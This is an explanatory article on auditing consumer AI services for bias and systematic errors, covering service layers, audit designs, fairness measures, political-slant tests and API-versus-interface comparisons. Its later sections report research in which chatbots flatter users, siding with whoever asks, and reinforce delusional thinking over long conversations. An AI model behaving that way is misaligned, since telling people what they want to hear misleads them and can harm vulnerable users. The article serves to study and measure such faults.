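# Auditing consumer AI services for bias and systematic errors

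## What an audit of a consumer AI service tests

An audit of a consumer AI service is a planned test that supports a stated claim about how the service behaves. The maker of the service or someone else may run it. The service may be a chatbot, a search engine that writes its own answers, a shopping assistant or a program that sets prices. Auditors mostly look for whether the service treats some people worse than others or repeatedly makes the same kind of error.

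A consumer AI product is built around a *model*, the trained network that produces the text, score or image. The company adds instructions, memory, search, filters and an *interface*, the app or web page customers use. The *service* is all of these together, so an audit of the service differs from a test of the model.

### One question on its way through a service

Suppose a tenant who moved to a new US state two years ago is about to leave her flat there. She asks a chatbot how long her landlord has to return her deposit. The law allows 30 days in her old state and 21 days in her new one, so the right answer is 21 days. Any of seven layers of the service can cause a wrong answer.

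Software first picks the model that will answer. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, the choice depends on what the customer pays. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model of its family, while many paying customers can use GPT-6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. A customer who reaches a usage limit may continue with another model, so our tenant could get a careful answer one day and a sloppy one the next from the same account. The selection can also fail. When users complained about the new GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed a failed "autoswitcher" that had made the model seem "way dumber", as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported.

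The next layer is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the customer's words. An instruction to be brief could lead the model to omit the sentence telling the tenant that the limit differs by state. A far more serious failure occurred in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began to make statements about violence against white people in South Africa. Its maker, xAI, attributed them to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, The Decoder (2025) reported. After Grok posted antisemitic material that July, xAI blamed a software update "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in clearing its model.

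*Memory* is what the service has stored about the customer. If it still lists the tenant's old state, the service may tell her "30 days". OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives a similar example, in which a user who is back home from a trip asks for take-out and gets a list of places in Singapore. Memory can also tilt an answer without making it wrong. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the ten search results stayed the same and only a short remembered note about the user changed. Across 3,000 trials, a note that the user likes to read a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note about a houseplant on the user's desk had no detectable effect, so the content of the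 note mattered. Hagar ran the models in open-source software rather than in the companies' apps, so the figures show how memory can affect these models but not how often it affects real customers' answers.

Then the service may search the web. ChatGPT typically rewrites the customer's question into one or more search queries, and may draw on saved memories and an approximate location to do so, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. If the tenant's internet connection appears to come from another state, the rewritten query could name that state, and the service would then use the wrong page even if every later step worked correctly.

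The model can give a wrong answer even when it has been given the right page, for instance by replying "30 days" because that figure is more common in its training data. This part of the audit also covers the systems that run the model. In August 2025, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's answers to English questions, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

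Filters check the user's input and the model's output. If the tenant mentions that her landlord threatened to hurt her, a filter for violent content might block her harmless legal question. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6's safeguards against risky biological and cybersecurity requests can occasionally affect legitimate ones.

The last thing to test is the display. A small screen might hide the line that says which state's law the answer describes. The classic case long predates chatbots. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, recount how American Airlines ran SABRE, a booking system that listed flights from many airlines. The airline's staff noticed that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best one, and set the sorting criteria to favour American's own flights, a practice they called "screen science". The bias came from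 the order of the flights, all of which were real.

A sound model can thus sit in a faulty service, and in spring 2026 several did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its programming assistant to three separate changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
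- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour. Users found the assistant forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16 a new line in the system prompt capped the length of replies. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from it, and the company removed the line on April 20.

None of the three faults affected the *API*, the connection through which developers' programs send requests to a model. Anyone who tested the same models through the API in those weeks would have missed them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that this problem is not limited to one product.

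### Chance, pattern and bias

A language model generates text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next word and drawing one, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Errors that vary this way are *random*, whereas *systematic errors* recur under identifiable conditions.

An overall error rate often hides systematic errors. Suppose a service answers 1,000 questions about tenants' deposits, 500 from each of two states, and gets 40 wrong, for an overall error rate of 4%. If each state has 20 wrong answers, the error rate doesn't differ by state. If one has 36 and the other has 4, the rates are 7.2% and 0.8%. Chance still decides which tenants within each state get a wrong answer, but the gap between the states is systematic, provided the sample is large enough to rule out luck.

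A systematic fault can look random for weeks. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. The share grew after a routine change on August 29 and reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Customers who landed on a wrong server tended to stay on it, so some were badly affected while others noticed nothing. Two other bugs overlapped with this one. Each bug had a definite cause, but the mixture of reports looked to Anthropic like "random, inconsistent degradation".

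*Bias* is a systematic difference in treatment or quality between groups of people or between viewpoints, judged against a stated standard. People often leave out the standard, though the verdict can depend on it. In Hagar's experiment, each question came with ten search results. Three each were from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. With no memory, all six models leaned left in the first three sources they cited, scoring from -0.10 to -0.36 on a scale where -1 means all three lean left. That is bias under a standard of equal representation. Under a standard that puts the most reliable source first, an auditor can't tell whether these scores show bias until someone has rated the articles' reliability.

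### What an auditor can reach

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send requests and see outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can inspect the model's internal values and parameters. *Documentary access* covers the code, logs, training details, internal test results and written policies related to the model, as well as the staff who can explain them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls most of this "outside-the-box" access, and notes that outsiders often get only black-box access through an API, at the developer's discretion.

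"Grey-box" is used less consistently. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, it means a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it uses to choose each word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to logs, system prompts and stored search material, but not the model's parameters. A business that builds a service on another company's model usually has this second kind of access.

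White-box access reaches only one of the seven layers, though it sounds like the most complete kind. Inspecting Claude's parameters would not have revealed the idle-session bug, because the bug was in the product's code. For many faults in consumer services, documents and logs are more useful than the model's internals. How much an auditor can find with black-box access alone is disputed.

### Audits, red teaming and benchmarks

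*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as checking a claim against evidence, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. For a consumer service, the claim is usually about how often something happens. An auditor might send a chatbot 400 questions like those tenants actually ask, find 12 wrong answers, and report a 3% error rate for such questions, with a margin of error.

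In *red teaming*, testers act as adversaries and try to make the system fail once. A red team might spend a week trying to get the chatbot to help a tenant forge a receipt. One success proves that the failure is possible, which may be reason enough to fix it, but doesn't show how many tenants will encounter it. The 400-question audit could easily miss this failure.

Sandvig and colleagues made a similar distinction for online platforms. They argued that a single odd recommendation on YouTube could have many causes and becomes a problem only as part of a widespread pattern. They acknowledged that trial and error can catch some harms. A few tries can reveal a lot when a fault follows a fixed rule. In their example, a researcher found Google's own health pages in first place for every health keyword he tried, apparently because of a hard-coded rule.

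A *benchmark* scores models on the same fixed set of questions so that their scores are comparable. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Benchmarks need right answers, and Hagar points out that much of what matters in a service has none. There is no right answer, for example, to which newspapers a chatbot should cite, but an audit can still test how the citations change when one thing about the user changes. A benchmark can provide some of the evidence for an audit, but a good score is not enough to certify the service. Anthropic's usual checks before the faults of August 2025 included benchmarks, but its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting.

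### From landlords to platforms

The audit method comes from research on discrimination rather than from accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Two testers, alike in everything relevant except race, would ask about the same home. Employment researchers sent real employers equivalent résumés, some under the name Emily and some under the name Lakisha, and compared the replies. The designs stayed simple, often just random assignment and a comparison of two percentages, partly because the results had to persuade courts.

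Sandvig and colleagues carried the idea over to online platforms in 2014. They saw one large difference. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas an audit of a search engine is about that company, which can fight back. They set out five designs:

- In a *code audit*, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. The group doubted that this would work, since companies keep their code secret and no program contains a line that announces illegal discrimination. The objection has more force for a language model, whose behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than written rules.
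- In a *noninvasive user audit*, ordinary users report or share what the platform showed them. Nobody varies anything, so causes stay unclear, and people misremember.
- In a *scraping audit*, a program sends repeated requests and records the results. This suits descriptive questions.
- In a *sock puppet audit*, programs pose as users who differ in a chosen attribute. It is the closest relative of the paired testers and gives the most control, but the group expected trouble with platforms' terms of service and with US computer-fraud law as it stood.
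- In a *crowdsourced audit*, hired people or volunteers make the requests. The group thought this the most promising design, with cost as its main drawback.

The list has held up well. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) adapted it for regulators and added audits through an API. Hagar's experiment goes beyond the list by changing one component inside the system and keeping the others fixed, but this means it no longer tests the product that customers use.

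### Who audits, and what for

Companies audit their own services to decide whether a change is fit to release, or to find out what broke. They have access to every layer of the service, and they choose what to publish. A hired firm sees only what its contract allows. Its client usually wants an assurance to show others, so the exact wording of the claim and the scope of the audit are worth reading closely.

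Regulators want to know whether a service complies with the law. *AI Forensics* describes a regulator who arrives after an incident as a typical black-box investigator, who needs the company's cooperation to look deeper. For this reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that regulators need explicit legal powers. It also argued that technical tests must be combined with interviews and access to internal policies.

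Academic researchers look for causes and general patterns; recent audits have covered personalization, content moderation and chatbots that reinforce delusions. Journalists look for a fault the public should know about, and one well-documented case may be enough for a story. Consumer groups want to tell people which service to trust or to press a company for a remedy, so they need to compare products. All three usually have little more than black-box access.

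Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes. In both of Anthropic's episodes, customers were complaining about worse answers before the company's own tests could reproduce the problem.

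## Turning a suspicion into a claim that can be tested

An audit usually begins when somebody notices something odd. In 2020 a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic cropping showed only him. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how other users then uploaded test images and built on one another's results. Twitter had tested the cropping for bias before launch and missed the problem. In another case from the paper, an entrepreneur found that his credit limit on the Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score.

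The two cases ended differently, and nobody could have predicted either result from the posts alone. Twitter's own study in 2021 found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white faces, a real fault but far smaller than the near-certain preference the viral pictures suggested. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants and found no unlawful discrimination.

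### Where suspicions come from

Users are good at finding faults that a company never thought to look for. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning software. The team learned only after launch that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

Companies can also pay for leads by running a *bias bounty*, a contest with prizes for demonstrating a fault. Twitter held an early one in 2021 and gave entrants its cropping model to experiment on. The winner used computer-generated faces to show that the model favoured younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned ones. Entrants win by finding the worst case they can, so their examples are even less typical than those in complaints.

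Logs can raise a suspicion before anyone complains. Suppose customers who write in Spanish rephrase their questions twice as often as customers who write in English. They may be getting worse answers or asking harder questions.

None of these leads gives an error rate. Suppose a service gives 1,000 wrong answers to each of two equally large groups, and people in one group report one wrong answer in ten while people in the other report one in a hundred. The company receives 100 complaints from the first group and 10 from the second, though it served both equally badly. Complaints also don't show how many answers the service gave in total, so 40 bad answers could be 40 out of a thousand or out of a million. A test set built from known failures can't give a rate for ordinary use either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates on such a set don't represent average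 use.

### Writing the claim first

Suppose complaints suggest that a chatbot gives tenants worse answers in Spanish. "The chatbot is biased against Spanish speakers" is too vague to test, because almost any result could be read as supporting it. A testable version might be:

> In the free version of the app, tenants who ask in Spanish how long a landlord has to return a deposit get a wrong deadline at least 3 percentage points more often than tenants who ask in English. A deadline is wrong if it differs from the one in the state's law.

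A testable claim names the service, the users, the behaviour, the standard and the size of difference that matters. If the behaviour is vague, the result is especially hard to interpret. In 2026 Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and reported that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error. More than half of the answers must therefore have failed in some other way, and the 90% figure doesn't show which.

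The auditor should base the threshold for a meaningful difference on its consequences. If 100,000 tenants a month ask in Spanish, a gap of 3 percentage points means 3,000 more wrong deadlines each month. A gap of 0.1 points means 100 more, and the company might reasonably fix something else first. The threshold also affects how many questions the auditor has to ask.

Auditors write down the claim before testing because anyone who looks at enough comparisons will find a difference. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons and none involves a real difference, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. An unexpected difference found this way is a new suspicion, which the auditor needs to test with new questions.

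### Measures of error and unequal treatment

The tenant claim uses the *difference in error rates*, $e_A - e_B$, where each $e$ is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. The error rates for the deposit questions from two states are 7.2% and 0.8%, a difference of 6.4 percentage points. Giving both rates helps because a 6.4-point rise from 0.8% to 7.2% is a ninefold increase, while the same rise from 43.6% to 50% is an increase of about 15%.

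An error rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors. One question in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test for stereotypes, is which of two book-club organisers was forgetful, the 78-year-old or the 22-year-old. In the accompanying text, it was the younger. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 answered 89.9% of such questions correctly when the text gave the answer. Its bias score was −0.91%, close to zero, which would mean that the errors lean neither toward stereotypes nor away from them.

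Answers can also be correct for everyone but worse for some groups. The *gap in quality of service* is the difference between two groups' average scores, $\bar{q}_A - \bar{q}_B$. If graders score completeness from 0 to 4, and answers in English average 3.4 and answers in Spanish 2.9, the gap is 0.5. Every Spanish answer might be slightly less complete, or about one in seven might score 0 while the rest are as good as the English ones. Both patterns give about the same average, so the auditor should look at the individual scores too.

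When a service grants or refuses something, such as a refund or a discount, auditors often compare two groups using the *ratio of selection rates*, which is the lower rate divided by the higher one. If a service approves 30 of 100 requests from one group and 50 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from 1978 US hiring guidelines, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The result depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Approval rates of 90% and 98% pass, with a ratio of 0.92, but the refusal rates are then 10% and 2%, so one group is refused five times as often.

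In a matched test, the auditor sends pairs of requests that differ in one feature and calculates the *share of pairs treated differently*, $(b + c)/n$. Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $b$ is the number in which only the first version got the better result, and $c$ is the number in which only the second did. Suppose that, of 200 pairs, only the English version gets a refund in 24 and only the Spanish version in 6. Then the service treated 15% of the pairs differently, and the net disadvantage for Spanish is (24 − 6)/200, or 9 percentage points. If the split had been 15 and 15, the share would still be 15% but the net disadvantage would be zero, a result that chance alone might produce.

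The *severity-weighted error rate* gives serious errors more weight. It equals $\sum_k w_k n_k / N$, where $n_k$ is the number of errors of grade $k$, $w_k$ is their weight and $N$ is the number of answers. Suppose version A of a service makes 30 minor errors in 1,000 answers, and version B makes 10 minor errors and 5 serious ones that could cost a tenant her deposit. B's unweighted error rate is half of A's, 1.5% against 3%. But if a minor error has weight 1 and a serious one weight 10, B scores 0.06 and A scores 0.03, so B is worse. The two versions tie if a serious error has weight 4, and B scores better at any lower weight. The choice of weight is a value judgement, so a careful auditor also publishes the unweighted counts.

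### When two measures disagree

Suppose an AI assistant handles refund claims for a shop. The auditor knows which claims were valid and compares customers who write in English with those who write in Spanish.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200 | 200 |
| Valid claims approved | 108 of 120 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Invalid claims approved | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| All claims approved | 116 (58%) | 84 (42%) |

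The error rates are the same for both groups, so by that measure the assistant is fair. But the ratio of selection rates is 42/58, or 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule.

Other numbers would generally produce a gap too. Let $p$ be the share of a group's claims that are valid, $T$ the share of valid claims approved, and $F$ the share of invalid claims approved. The group's approval rate is $pT + (1-p)F$. If $T$ and $F$ are the same for both groups, their approval rates differ by $(p_A - p_B)(T - F)$, which here is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The gap disappears only if both groups have the same share of valid claims or if the assistant approves valid and invalid claims equally often, which would make it useless. A perfect assistant would do even worse on the four-fifths rule, because it would approve 60% and 40% of claims, for a ratio of 0.67.

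An audit of refund decisions needs a defined measure of fairness. Error rates seem like a better standard than approval rates because a claim is either valid or not, but they depend on someone's judgment of which claims were valid. If the shop's staff demanded more proof from Spanish-speaking customers when making those judgments, equal error rates would hide the bias, and a gap in approval rates might be the only visible sign of it.

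### Political slant, where people dispute the standard

Questions about political slant often have no agreed right answer to compare an AI's answer with. Slant became a pressing issue for AI companies in July 2025, when the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test for it that autumn, while the administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

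OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides bias into five behaviours: dismissing the user's political view, amplifying it, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing to answer without good reason. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged ones a moderate amount, with charged liberal questions having the strongest effect.

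OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and programming. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones. The evaluation also left out web search, so it doesn't cover slant in the choice of sources.

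Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests for help on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair come from opposing sides. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for *even-handedness*. The test separately measures refusals and how often answers acknowledge opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

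The comparison wasn't quite like for like, because Anthropic ran its own models with the Claude app's system prompt, which instructs them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledged that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. As graders, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a large gap for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one merely said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how the grader interprets even-handedness.

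The two companies' definitions can lead to opposite verdicts. A chatbot that enthusiastically agrees with every user, left or right, could do well on Anthropic's even-handedness measure, because both sides get equally good help, but OpenAI's test would penalise it for amplifying the user's views. Edwards (2025) argued in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that OpenAI never really defines bias and is mostly measuring sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. That seems right about some of the five behaviours, but another of them, one-sided coverage, is bias in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's researchers expected the public to perceive more bias than their test found, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

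Anthropic still uses its test, and in September 2026 it reported 98.3% even-handedness for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. These figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2025, because the Claude models were tested with a system prompt that year and Anthropic has since updated the evaluation. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the 2025 evaluation but gives no new scores.

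Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, criticise the company tests as opaque, confined to a US liberal–conservative divide and lacking human evaluations. The charge of opacity fits Anthropic poorly, since it published its prompts and grading instructions. Outside researchers have already used its rubric in *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. They also calculated whether answers against a position contain more refusals and hedging than answers for it. This shows which side any imbalance favours, which an even-handedness score of 94% alone does not.

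Outside tests have problems too. A Washington Post test of popular chatbots, published in June 2026, found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

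A replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, got similar results for GPT-5.5 with the Post's instructions, which capped answers at 30 words. Without the cap, the left-only share fell to 62%, and with none of the instructions it fell to 34%. The author then kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This filter removed questions such as whether the US should conquer territory for resources, and the share fell to 15.8%.

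Removing the word limit makes the test more realistic, but dropping questions changes the standard by tying the political centre to what the two parties' voters currently think. An answer could then come to count as slanted because a party moved. One commenter also objected that a model could always mention both sides, always recommend the left-wing policy and still count as balanced. When the author had AI graders look for any leftward preference, they found one in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's.

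Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that complete neutrality is impossible but that AI systems can approximate it. To measure how close a system comes, Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from people on both sides of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval equal. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed issues without knowing which model had written them. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

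| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |

GPT and Llama have the widest gaps here and also had the lowest even-handedness scores in Anthropic's test, although most of the model versions differ. For xAI, which makes Grok, the results differ when the measure is perceived slant. In a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, described by Harrison (2025) for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, voters of both parties rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning.

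Approval has weaknesses as a standard. People may reject a fair answer just because it mentions the other side. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-sided answer than for one that argued their position. Both sides might also approve of something false. The researchers limited the study to questions of values. They expect that having to satisfy opponents will encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

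An auditor can still make a testable claim about slant by stating the standard in the claim. If the claim is that the two sides' average approval differs by no more than 0.05, only Grok's default answers pass. If the claim is that each side's approval is at least 0.65, all five defaults fail. The two-sided GPT answer passes both tests.

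## Reaching the service as its customers do

The claim about Spanish-speaking tenants concerns the free version of an app, so the auditor needs to know what answers its users get. Typing thousands of questions into the app would take weeks. A program can send them through the API in an afternoon, so most researchers use the API. But an API request may bypass the company's system prompt, memory, filters and choice of model.

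The table compares six routes. Some of them overlap, since either a person or a program can operate an invented account.

| Route | Cost and scale | What is realistic about it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Cheap; up to millions of questions | The model, or something close to it | Layers that exist only in the customer's product |
| Interface, by hand | Hours of labour; tens or hundreds of conversations | The whole product | Small differences and rare errors |
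| Interface, by automated browser | Engineering and upkeep; thousands of questions | The whole product | Customers' own histories |
| Invented accounts | Each account needs a plausible history | The product's response to a known history | Whether real customers have such histories |
| Volunteers or paid users | Recruiting and coordination; usually hundreds of people | Real accounts, devices and locations | Control over how the people differ |
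| Donated chat histories | Cheap per conversation, but heavy privacy work | What customers asked and what they got | The cause of an answer, and customers who donate nothing |

Volume matters most to studies that follow answers over time. MIT researchers studied 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 US election, more than anyone could collect by hand. They found that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as candidate, the models associated Biden less strongly with almost every adjective except "incompetent", Fortune (2025) reported.

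### Benchmark questions by both routes

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, four Stanford researchers sent identical questions to seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) through both the API and the web interface between March and May 2026. Nine benchmarks covered general knowledge and reasoning, stereotypes, sycophancy and factual recall. Six of the benchmarks contain 28,659 questions in total, too many to send through a web interface, so the researchers used 858 especially informative ones.

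Even so, with the other three benchmarks and five runs of every question, each system had to answer about 7,300 questions by each route. The researchers sent no more than 150 every three hours, to limit the load on the sites and avoid triggering their bot detection. At that pace, a single account running nonstop would need six days per system.

A difference between the routes could easily have had some other cause, so the researchers tried to rule out five of them:

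- A company may send different customers to different models. All accounts with one company had the same subscription, and all requests came from the same network.
- Earlier chats may affect an answer. The researchers switched off memory and chat history, and asked every question in a new chat in a browser with no stored data.
- The interface may search the web. They turned off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's search had no off switch, so they added an instruction not to use it.
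- Models change over time. Their software held each question until every session was ready, then sent it by both routes within seconds.
- Formatting may confuse the grader. They stripped the interface's answers to plain text and graded both sets in the same way.

Every system did worse through its interface than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. GPT 5.4 Thinking had the widest gap, at 4.6 points, and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking had the narrowest, at 1.9. For comparison, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points when both ran through the API.

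Individual benchmarks varied much more. The widest gap, 28.4 points, came from a test of sycophancy built on forum posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly. Each post is paired with a version that reverses who was in the wrong. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is just agreeing with whoever asks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did this far more often in the interface than through the API. On a few benchmarks, some systems scored higher in the interface.

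The route also changed which system came out ahead, even between models from the same company:

| Benchmark | System | API | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Stereotypes | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

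Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a general-knowledge benchmark where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was only 0.11. On another, where scores ranged from 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. A consumer group can probably trust an API test to separate a very bad chatbot from a very good one, but not to rank close competitors.

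Answers were also less consistent in the interface than through the API. The study measured *test-retest agreement*, here the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. If a system gets a question right in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs agree, so agreement for that question is 60%. Agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the interface, a gap of 2.1 points. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap was 5.6 points.

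The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the interface by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly for five of the systems. Consistency fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's 94.8%, so the hidden instructions may well explain why the interface's answers vary more. But adding the prompts barely changed the average absolute difference in accuracy, which went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing how randomly the models chose their words had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight tests. Changing how much they reasoned had an effect of 2.2 points in one test.

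Companies rarely reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the interface, so the two routes may have reached different models. The study therefore can't attribute the gap to any one layer, though this makes no difference to a customer who gets the worse answer. Most of its questions were standardised benchmark items, and web search was off, so 3.4 points is a poor estimate of the gap for questions about deposits.

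If the app lowered accuracy equally in English and Spanish, an API test could still correctly measure the difference between the two languages. The wide variation between benchmarks gives little reason to expect an equal drop.

### Health questions and long conversations

The API may be good enough for some claims. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service and put each one to ChatGPT and to the matching API three times. They tested GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 this way, and also tried GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT Health, a part of the app for personal health questions.

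The clearest differences were in presentation. GPT-5.3's answers averaged 377 words in the app and 268 through the API, and the app's were easier to read. The app asked the patient for more information in 76% of answers, compared with 54% for the API. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, with 52% in the app and 77% through the API. Using the GPT-5.3 gap to correct GPT-5.4's API results would therefore have moved them further from the app's.

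The cited sources also differed between routes, but some of that difference was due to chance. Two answers obtained by the same route shared only 17% to 18% of the web pages they cited, while answers obtained by different routes shared 10.9%. The effect of the route is the gap between those figures, which is much smaller than the 10.9% alone would suggest.

By the same comparison, the medical content barely differed. Two GPT-5.3 answers shared about 65% of the diagnoses, tests and other medical concepts they added when both came from the app or both from the API, and about 62% when one came from each. An audit of which conditions a chatbot brings up could therefore lose little by using the API. The researchers compared what the answers mentioned, not whether the advice was right, so the result doesn't show whether the API is good enough for measuring medical errors.

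The researchers selected ChatGPT Health for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. A parent asking about a sick child might therefore get a different product from an adult asking about the same symptoms in herself.

The choice between the API and the interface can matter much more in long conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario for 20 turns with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the interface, making 56 conversations. For the interface tests, research assistants copied every message between the two windows by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such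 as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help.

GPT-4o behaved about twice as badly through the API as in the interface, measured by the frequency and strength of harmful behaviour. It also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the interface as through the API. GPT-5 behaved worse in the interface, but the difference was smaller. Testing only through the API would have overstated the improvement customers got from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

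The single-question tests above can't show how behaviour changes during a conversation. In the interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help at similar rates overall. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, with a peak at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation continued. GPT-4o would have scored better on this measure in an audit that stopped after five messages.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. In August, GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was about the reverse. The model name in the API, the 14 scenarios and the AI grader were the same both times. The two runs may have differed in small ways, but a difference in the testing setup is unlikely to explain the reversal, because GPT-4o's results hardly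 changed between the two dates.

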